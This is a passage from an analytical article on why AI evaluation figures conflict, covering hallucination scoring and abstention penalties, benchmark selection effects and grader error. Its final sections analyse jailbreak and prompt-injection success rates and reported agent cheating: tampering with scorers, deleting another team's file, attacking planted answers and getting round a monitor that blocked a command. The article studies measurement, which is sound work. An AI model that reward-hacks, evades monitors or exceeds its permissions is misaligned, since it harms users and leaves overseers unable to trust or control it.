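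Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the second part of the argument is that developers have little reason to insist on it. Suppose the model's best guess has a probability q of being right. Under accuracy scoring, a guess scores q points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A model that guesses when uncertain will therefore have higher accuracy than an otherwise identical model that always admits uncertainty.

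Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might count as an unhelpful reply and earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

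The mathematics is sound, and OpenAI's own SimpleQA results illustrate it. It is less certain how far scoring explains the behaviour of real models. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so a developer can resist the incentive to guess. But Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its widely quoted Intelligence Index, so wrong answers now lower a developer's score there. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the benchmark, and two of its successors have rates of 4% and 11% on the second. Such a drop would be expected if developers respond to scoring, though the questions changed and Google may have had other reasons.

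### Penalties and confidence thresholds

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues favour is an old one from school examinations, taking away marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − L(1 − q).

This is above zero only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty a tester should set so that a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above t:

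L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Plain accuracy sets L at 0. The net score sets it at 1, so it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong. Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and none for a wrong answer has the same effect, because it only rescales the scores.

With the F-score, by contrast, the threshold depends on the model's current score. Attempting one more question, with probability q of being right, adds q to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the denominator, which improves the score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5-thinking-mini, with an F-score of 30%, would gain from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. This encourages weak models to guess more freely than strong ones, which is hard to justify.

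A penalty can guide a model's answers during a test only if the prompt states it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. For example, a question might state that a wrong answer loses 3 points and that the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. The instructions for AA-Omniscience state that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model that responds by answering only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that happens to use a 50% threshold.

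When Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on OpenAI's two small models, a sentence or two in the prompt greatly increased one model's errors. With no stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini (their name for the newer model) got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy under this instruction was slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so the older model's apparent advantage had come from guessing.

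They also tested whether open rubrics would make it worthwhile for developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. On the standard version of SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its net score rose from 5 to 28. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the scoring rule was stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

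The result at zero penalty is weaker than it looks, because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The results with a penalty are more convincing, and they also show how overconfident the models were. When wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero without the added check, even though it had been given the rule. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

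### Objections to penalties

Setting a penalty for wrong answers requires a judgment about how much harm they do, which varies between users. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift. In some comparisons, the choice of penalty hardly affects the ranking. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04 points, so o4-mini is better only for users to whom a wrong answer does almost no harm.

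At the top of the AA-Omniscience board, though, the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.1 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but Fable wins if it loses less than about 0.54 points. In its original paper, Artificial Analysis suggested that a future version might lower the penalty to half a point. The two models would then be almost level, with Fable at about 57 and Carbon at about 56. A student who checks every answer and a pharmacist who can't could reasonably choose different models from the same results. Open rubrics allow a tester to report scores at several penalties, which is fairer than choosing one for everybody. They are also less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely tell a model how confident it should be.

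Many answers also don't fit the categories. A model asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment might reply that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Artificial Analysis instructs its grader to count this as an abstention, although Ginet is correct. If the model had written only "probably Goldman", the grader would likely count the answer as wrong under the same instructions. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by putting "I don't know, but" before every doubtful guess. It would get no credit for correct guesses, and users would still read the same wrong names.

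The abstention category also includes refusals that have nothing to do with whether the model knows the answer. If a model declines a biology question because its safety rules forbid the subject, the grader treats the refusal like an admission of ignorance, and the hallucination rate falls. Anthropic's Fable models can pass such questions to another model instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, when testing Claude Fable 5 across the Intelligence Index, so its score partly reflects a different model's answers.

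Longer answers are even harder to classify, because a model may be able to supply one fact reliably but not the next. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a short overview of a person or thing that includes three particular facts. Each correct fact earns a point, and a complete abstention also earns one. "I don't know" scores the same as an answer with one correct fact and two false ones, even though both false ones may mislead the reader. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories of correct, wrong and abstention are too simple for phrases such as "I would guess", and they leave the problem to future work.

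Finally, penalties can produce a model that is too cautious to be useful. Abstaining helps only when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, and none of the six measures shows how often that is the case. Testers can find out by making the model guess. In the SimpleQA rerun, telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised the share of questions it attempted by about 62 percentage points. Correct answers rose by only 6 points, while wrong answers rose by 56. About nine in ten of the answers it had held back would have been wrong, so its caution was well placed.

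*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much less favourable trade-off. Eleven models listed the information they needed for each of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, rated their confidence in it, and abstained if their average confidence was below 90%. Wrong answers fell by about a third, from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%. But correct answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%, and Şenol classes more than two-thirds of the abstentions as "lost value". The method gave up about two correct answers for each wrong one it prevented. By the penalty formula, that is worthwhile only for users who would rather have no answer than one with less than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

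## How the choice of questions, settings and graders changes the result

Two testers can agree on what a hallucination is, divide by the same total and still get very different rates for one model. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about high-stakes subjects. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%. Both tests compared the same two models, so the prompts probably account for most of the gap. The tools a model is allowed to use and the grader's mistakes can also change the result.

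### What the main factuality tests sample

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with one correct answer. Its question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Google DeepMind later cut the set to 1,000 questions for SimpleQA Verified, removing duplicates and doubtful answers and balancing the topics. Anthropic's internal 100Q-Hard has 100 obscure questions, such as how the Californian grocery Berkeley Bowl got its name, that people wrote to draw false answers from the Claude 2 models of 2023. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis wanted to test professional knowledge rather than trivia, so it chose six fields that account for 44% of US wages. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources.

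All four tests are closed-book. Vectara instead gives models an article to summarize, then uses a smaller model trained for the purpose to find statements that the article doesn't support. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite averages scores from four tests: questions from memory, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. OpenAI also builds tests from ChatGPT conversations. These tests resemble everyday use more closely, but outsiders can't inspect them.

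| Test | What it samples | What the model may use | How the tester chose the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short questions on many subjects | Memory | At least one of four OpenAI answers was wrong |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions | Memory | Corrected and rebalanced SimpleQA |
| 100Q-Hard | Obscure questions | Memory | Likely to mislead Claude 2 models |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Professional facts on 42 topics | Memory | Hard for current models |
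| Vectara | Summaries of articles | The article | Range of subjects and lengths |
| FACTS | Questions, images and documents | Memory, web search or a document | Separate rules for each part |
| OpenAI's flagged conversations | Chats containing errors | Not stated | Users reported an error |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model had the best net score on AA-Omniscience. On Vectara's test that month, 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller Google model. Broad knowledge helps a model answer questions from memory, but it doesn't help the model stick to what an article says, and may make it more likely to add information that isn't there.

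Rankings can also change between subjects within a single benchmark. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the model with the highest overall score would not have chosen the best one for health questions.

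A more recent case is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines AA-Omniscience with tests of coding, science and office work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Argon scored 53 at its launch in September, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three tests from the index, added two and revised three others. On the new version, Astra scored 57, Sol 55 and Argon 50. Argon had gone from one point ahead of Sol to five points behind, although nobody had announced a change to either model.

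Chance also affects scores more when a test has fewer questions. On a random set of 100 questions, a model that knows the answers to half of all such questions will usually score between 40% and 60%. With 3,000 questions, the range narrows to about 48% to 52%. A five-point change could therefore be chance on 100Q-Hard but almost certainly isn't on AA-Omniscience.

### Selection by past failure

Several of these tests contain questions that earlier models got wrong. These questions make the tests harder, which is useful when most models answer ordinary questions correctly, but they also make newer models look better than they are.

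Suppose a developer runs its current model on 1,000 prompts and the model has a 20% chance of error on each. About 200 answers will be wrong. The developer saves those 200 prompts as a test. If it runs the same model on them again, the chance of error on each is still 20%, so only about 40 answers will be wrong. If the developer compared those 40 errors with the original 200, it would report an 80% reduction even though the model had not changed.

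Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen because a measurement was extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. Medical researchers see it when they recruit patients whose blood pressure was high on one visit. Their average reading falls by the next visit even if they take a placebo, which is one reason a trial needs a control group.

Real prompts aren't equally difficult, and the size of the effect depends on how much they vary. Let p be the old model's chance of error on a given prompt. The prompt enters the test with probability p and, once there, produces another error with probability p. The old model's expected error rate on the test is therefore

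E[p²] / E[p],

where E is the average over all the original prompts. If p is 20% everywhere, this gives 20%, as in the example. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 prompts always produce an error and the other 900 do so one time in nine. The first run still yields about 200 errors, but about 111 of them recur, so the apparent reduction is 44%. If the same 200 prompts fail every time, there is no regression at all.

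The developer can fix this by running the old model again as a control group, with the same settings and grader as the new model. The comparison must use these fresh answers and exclude the old answers used to select the prompts. In the first example, the old model and a new model of the same quality would then each make about 40 errors.

Rerunning the old model does not remove all of the new model's advantage, because some errors are specific to one model. Suppose each model fails 200 of the 1,000 prompts, and fails the same ones every time it is run, but the two models have only 100 failures in common. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model fails 200 prompts and the new one fails 100. The new model seems twice as good, although both fail a fifth of the original prompts. A test made from the new model's failures would make the old model seem twice as good.

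This advantage always has the same direction if the models are otherwise alike. Let q be the new model's chance of error on a prompt. Its expected rate on the test is E[pq] / E[p]. If both models have the same average chance of error and the same spread between easy and hard prompts, the old model's rate exceeds the new one's by

E[(p − q)²] / (2 E[p]).

A square can't be negative, so the new model never scores worse on average. The two models tie only if they are equally likely to err on each prompt. In the example above, the formula gives 0.2 / 0.4, or 50 percentage points, which matches the gap between 100% and 50%. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing new prompts at random or by building the test from both models' failures.

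OpenAI's flagged conversations raise both issues. OpenAI reports the 37.3% as a comparison between two models, so it presumably ran both on the set, which would remove the effect of regression to the mean. It doesn't state which model made the errors that users flagged. If it was GPT-5.3 Instant, the set favours GPT-5.5 Instant. If the errors came from older models, the advantage is probably smaller and goes to whichever model shares fewer errors with them. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few of the plausible mistakes that do the most harm. Even if selection helped the new model, its improvement was smaller on this set than on the high-stakes prompts.

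SimpleQA's writers were trying to catch out particular OpenAI models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. 100Q-Hard does the same to particular Anthropic models. Artificial Analysis checked the difficulty of its questions against models from many laboratories, which spreads the disadvantage among them. But it acknowledges that questions written by OpenAI's GPT-5 may suit models of that family.

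Removing easy questions is the same kind of selection. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark. It removed the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and 20 others would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the reduced one. A newer model that couldn't solve some of the removed problems would no longer lose marks for them. The rule is public, so readers can see how it skews the scores.

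### Tools, effort and instructions

Web access probably affects the results of factual tests more than any other setting. It may explain much of the gap between GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rates with and without browsing, though the questions also differed. Artificial Analysis reasonably argues for testing without tools because a model needs some knowledge to search well. A model that doesn't recognize an acronym may look up the wrong thing. But people who use ChatGPT for facts usually have search available, and a test without tools doesn't measure how often answers are wrong after a search.

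Reasoning effort seems to matter much less for recall. On the original AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 56% on its second-highest setting and 57% on its highest. On v1.1, it measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% and 68% on the same two settings. More reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned. But it might affect whether the model detects its own uncertainty, so the hallucination rate could change more than accuracy.

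The wording of the instructions can have a large effect, as Kalai and colleagues found when they told GPT-5-mini to guess. In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis encourages models to admit ignorance but also tells them to reply with "JUST the answer (no explanation)". This leaves little room for a model that would normally add a sentence expressing uncertainty. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question without that instruction may get a more cautious reply.

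Some leaderboard entries include answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback" because these models can pass blocked questions to another model. The results match what a customer gets, but they are less suitable for comparing what two models know, because a model without a fallback loses the points for blocked questions. Artificial Analysis considers the effect of blocked questions on scores too small to matter.

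A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Artificial Analysis decided to ask each AA-Omniscience question only once after it ran a sample of models ten times each and found that their net scores barely changed. One run is enough for a test with thousands of questions, but it would not be enough for one as small as 100Q-Hard.

### The two rates for Gemini 4 Carbon

Two figures for one model can disagree for reasons other than a difference in settings. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) gives that rate for Google's Carbon on AA-Omniscience v1.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 11%.

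Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap, because both models were run at high effort, the highest setting Argon offers. Carbon's rate was 11%, while Argon, the Google model released a month earlier, had a rate of 4%. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) also reported that Carbon hallucinated more than Argon.

A change of denominator doesn't quite explain the 4.2% figure either. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42% is about 4.6% of all questions. Allowing for rounding, the value could be as low as about 4.4%, which is still above 4.2%.

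Voss most likely attributed Argon's result to Carbon. He describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This fits Argon, which had the lowest rate of any model and an accuracy of 48%. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis ranked it second. The gap between 4% and 11% is too large to be due to chance on this many questions, so the two Google models really differ. Carbon answers more questions correctly and guesses more often on the rest.

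### From AA-Omniscience v1 to v1.1

Readers who follow a model's score over time also need to know which version of a benchmark produced it. In the move to v1.1 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions, removed the 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. The grader, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original paper, is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

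Removing easy questions changes some measures but not others. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 incorrectly, and abstains on 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If 2,000 of the questions it answered correctly are removed, its accuracy falls to 40% and its net score to 10, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%.

| | 6,000 questions | 4,000 questions |
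|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Errors per question | 20% | 30% |
| Net score | 40 | 10 |
| Errors per non-correct response | 50% | 50% |

The model's answers are the same, but its accuracy has fallen by a third and its net score by three-quarters. Its hallucination rate, measured as errors per non-correct response, stays at 50% because the denominator excludes correct answers. An advantage of this metric is that if a model's rate did change between v1 and v1.1, the main causes must be the new and corrected questions, the new grader, or an update to the model.

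Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of v1.1. The scores were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points, which shows that the public questions are about as hard as the private ones. The comparison dates from the launch of v1.1, when developers had hardly had time to train their models on the public questions, so it doesn't show whether they have done so since. A gap that opens later would be a warning sign that they have.

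### Grader error

A grader's mistakes can change a hallucination rate even if everything else stays the same. Mistakes should be fairly rare when answers are short and the correct answer is known. Artificial Analysis compared several possible graders with people and chose the model that agreed best with the people, but its paper doesn't give the rate of agreement.

The instructions for that grader are inconsistent. A number has to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one example accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the right answer is 1.73. In another, "100.2 million" is correct where the key has 100 million. But "28.1 million" is only partly correct where the key has 28, because it gives more detail than required. Two careful graders could disagree about such answers. The effect on AA-Omniscience is probably small, since most mistakes are more obvious than these.

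Grading is much harder for ordinary conversations. The grader must split a response into claims and then find evidence on each. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that human assessors who checked the same claims agreed with its grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff then looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the assessors did.

OpenAI probably measured the 75% agreement on a sample with an unusual number of doubtful claims. On ChatGPT prompts, the grader marked 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims as wrong. For people to disagree with it on 25% of such claims, they would have had to mark at least 20.5% as wrong. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI found that the grader caught more errors than the people did. If the 75% did apply to typical claims, it would be low for measuring rare errors. When 95% of claims are true, a grader that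 approved every claim without reading it would agree with a perfect human assessor 95% of the time. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the sample, readers can't use the 75% to correct the published rates.

Two kinds of grading mistake have different effects. Let r be the true share of wrong claims, s the share of wrong claims that the grader catches, and f the share of correct claims that it marks as wrong. The reported rate is

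s × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of those but also rejects 3% of correct claims. The reported error rate is then about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. If a new model halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 3.8%, a drop of about 17% instead of 50%.

False alarms therefore make progress look smaller, and the problem grows as models improve and real errors become rarer. Missed errors are less of a problem for comparisons. If the grader rejects no correct claims but misses 20% of the wrong ones for both models, both reported rates are too low by the same proportion, and the percentage reduction is still right. The reduction becomes wrong if one model's errors are harder to spot, for instance because it writes more convincingly. If a developer published s and f, measured on a random sample that people had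 checked thoroughly, readers could make the correction themselves.

### The two GPT-5.5 figures

Artificial Analysis' 86% for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's 52.5% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant differ in almost every respect.

| | Artificial Analysis' 86% | OpenAI's 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT default |
| Type of figure | Absolute rate | Reduction relative to GPT-5.3 Instant |
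| Questions | 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics | High-stakes prompts, number not stated |
| Tools | None | Not stated |
| Unit | Answer to a question | Claim |
| Denominator | Responses that were not correct | Not stated |
| Grader | Another language model | Not stated |
| Tester | Third party | Developer |

A relative figure can't be compared directly with an absolute one. A reduction of 52.5% could mean that wrong claims fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate in its announcement.

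It is also unclear whether "fewer hallucinated claims" refers to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter and less wordy. If the old model made ten claims per answer and the new one makes seven, and one claim in ten is wrong in both cases, the number of false claims falls by 30% even though each claim is as reliable as before. Shorter answers are unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because they would have to contain less than half as many claims. Better searching might also contribute. OpenAI says the model has improved at deciding when to use web search, which would help it on a test with search switched on.

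On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, an OpenAI employee responded to the 86% by saying that "progress depends on how you measure it". The employee pointed out that the test had no web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use, and that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model. The test also gave no credit for a hedged answer such as "I think it's X", while a model that asked a clarifying question would do better even if it hallucinated afterwards. OpenAI's own test, built from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations, showed substantial improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

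Most of these objections are sound. The grading instructions support the points about hedging and clarifying questions, because a request for more context counts as an abstention, while "I think it's X" would probably count as an answer. The appeal to OpenAI's internal test is weaker, because the test uses prompts that once caused hallucinations, which can favour newer models. GPT-5.5's improvement on GPT-5.4 was also much larger when measured per claim than per response.

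The employee also argued that users should verify anything important whenever the rate is above 1%, whether it is 30% or 70%. This is good advice, but the two rates aren't equivalent, because users can see when a model's answer is "I don't know" but have to check its guesses to find out which are false.

Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more correct answers than its main rival, Claude Opus 4.7, but also about 17 more wrong ones. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a hallucination rate of 36% on the same test, and Artificial Analysis gives it a net score of 26. Together these imply that Opus 4.7 answered about 46% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, while GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly and 37% incorrectly.

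Part of the conflict remains, because on hard questions without web access, GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than Opus 4.7 when it didn't know the answer, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement contradicts that. A model can improve on its predecessor and still guess more than its competitors. The employee acknowledged the gap, praising Anthropic's results and hoping that OpenAI would catch up.

Neither figure shows whether GPT-5.5 Instant has the same habit. Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-5.5 without reasoning, but that may not be the model ChatGPT users get by default. An outside tester could find out by running GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on AA-Omniscience, with and without web search. The comparison also needs both models' absolute error rates on OpenAI's high-stakes prompts, which only OpenAI can supply.

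## The same problems in jailbreak, prompt injection and cheating rates

System cards also report how often attacks on a model succeed and how often the model cheats on tasks. These rates have the same six parts as a hallucination rate, so they can conflict for the same reasons. They are often very low, which makes them easy to misread. A small percentage can still mean a large risk if an attacker keeps trying, and it may be based on only one or two failures.

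### Attempts and attackers

Testers usually report jailbreak and prompt injection results as the share of attacks that succeed or the share that the model resists. OpenAI reports that average resistance to indirect prompt injection, where the attack is placed in outside material such as a web page, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was, although the gain in resistance looks modest.

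OpenAI averages these figures over single queries, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used earlier for errors in a response.

| | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, per attempt | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Attacks that succeed, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
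| At least one success in 15 attempts (calculated) | 44% | 3% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts (calculated) | 98% | 19% |
| At least one success in 1,000 attempts (calculated) | almost 100% | 88% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model is weak in a few situations and solid in the rest, repeating an attack in a solid one achieves nothing, so the average chance of success is lower than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than predicted. It is therefore safer to measure the result for a fixed number of attempts, called the attacker's budget. OpenAI does this in one of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

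Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts in its prompt injection test of Astra. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better than Sol in both Gray Swan's and OpenAI's tests, but the size of the difference varied. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in Gray Swan's test, while OpenAI's per-query figures imply that it would be about a fourteenth of Sol's over 15 attempts.

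The source of the attacks may explain much of the difference. OpenAI generated its test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red to train Astra. Gray Swan took its attacks from public competitions. A model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker better than it resists others. OpenAI guards against this in its test of known jailbreaks by taking half the prompts from an attacker it kept out of training.

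A competition's failure rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per model. In one run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is 3.4% of attempts, yet The Decoder reported that 100% of the agents failed at least once. Each model faced about 82,000 attempts on average, so even a model with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once. The 100% figure is therefore of little use for comparing the models.

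Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, describes a similar competition in November 2026. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so someone who succeeds with the tenth message has a success rate of 10%, while a tester who counted whole conversations would record 100%.

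Journalists can easily misreport the number of attempts behind such figures. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that prompt injection succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". The figure is probably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that failed on about 17% of single attempts would reach that figure.

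### Deliberately hard tests

OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. As with its hallucination test, it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. To see why, let h be the share of ordinary conversations that are as hard as those in the test. The error rate in ordinary use is then

h × (error rate on hard cases) + (1 − h) × (error rate on all others).

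The test measures only the error rate on hard cases. Suppose a model responds badly to 10% of them. If one conversation in 10,000 is that hard, these cases produce one bad response per 100,000 conversations. If one in 100 is that hard, they produce one per 1,000. Only the developer can estimate how common hard cases are, using its traffic. Choosing cases because models have failed them before also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI expected older models to do worse on its set of known jailbreaks because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models.

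OpenAI also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, so users should encounter fewer failures than the tests show. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of that model on requests related to biological misuse. With the classifiers off, an early configuration rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, as did every configuration with the full production safeguards. The refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have been close to zero or 100%, depending on the version and safeguards tested.

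### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes a task's check without doing the task as intended. In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

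The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
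| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model had at least 25 × 5 = 125 runs, the total if every scenario has one variant. Some scenarios probably have several, because no whole number of runs out of 125 gives 1.1% or 4.1%. With only 125 runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single run.

One failure in 125 independent runs is a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) of about 0.02% to 4.4%. Two failures in 250 runs would give the same rate, but with an upper limit of about 2.9%. Gray Swan's own interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, so a calculation based on 125 is reasonable.

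The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be chance. Astra cheated in one of 125 runs and Opus 5.5 in five, and two models equally likely to cheat would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in ten, and a gap that large between it and Astra would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, so it is probably real. Opus 5.5's improvement on Opus 5 is probably real too. The 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is borderline, but both cheat far more than any other model in the table. These estimates are rough because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, and because a few of the 190 possible pairs of models could differ this much by chance.

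More repeats would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how models behave in other scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats on 4% of all possible tasks and never on the rest. A random set of 25 tasks would include none of that 4% in 36% of cases, and the model's measured cheating rate would then be zero however often the tester repeated the tasks.

### OpenAI's figures for similar behaviour

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's September version, includes two tests of similar behaviour. In one, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. In the other, the model sees a warning or is denied access while doing simulated office work, and it fails if it looks for a way around the restriction.

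| | Gray Swan's cheating test | OpenAI's planted-answer test | OpenAI's warnings test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Rate | 0.8% | 0% | 19% |
| Behaviour counted | Any form of cheating | A substantial attack on the planted answer | An attempt to get round a barrier |
| Tasks | 25 ordinary scenarios | Very hard or impossible hacking problems | Mostly low-stakes office work |
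| Tester | Third party | Developer | Developer |

The same card reports rates of 0% and 19% for Astra, so someone could cite the first to praise it or the second to criticize it. Both tests show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, whose corresponding rates are 55.4% and 64%. Neither test's results can be compared with Gray Swan's 0.8%, because the model, the tasks and the definition of a failure all differ.

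Even one test can yield two rates. In a third test, a monitoring model blocks a command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. The card says that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the monitor's setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 0.29% for Sol on an "internal circumvention benchmark". This is evidently the narrower count, and it makes the older model look better, since the wider rate is 17 times as high. Astra scored zero on both counts.

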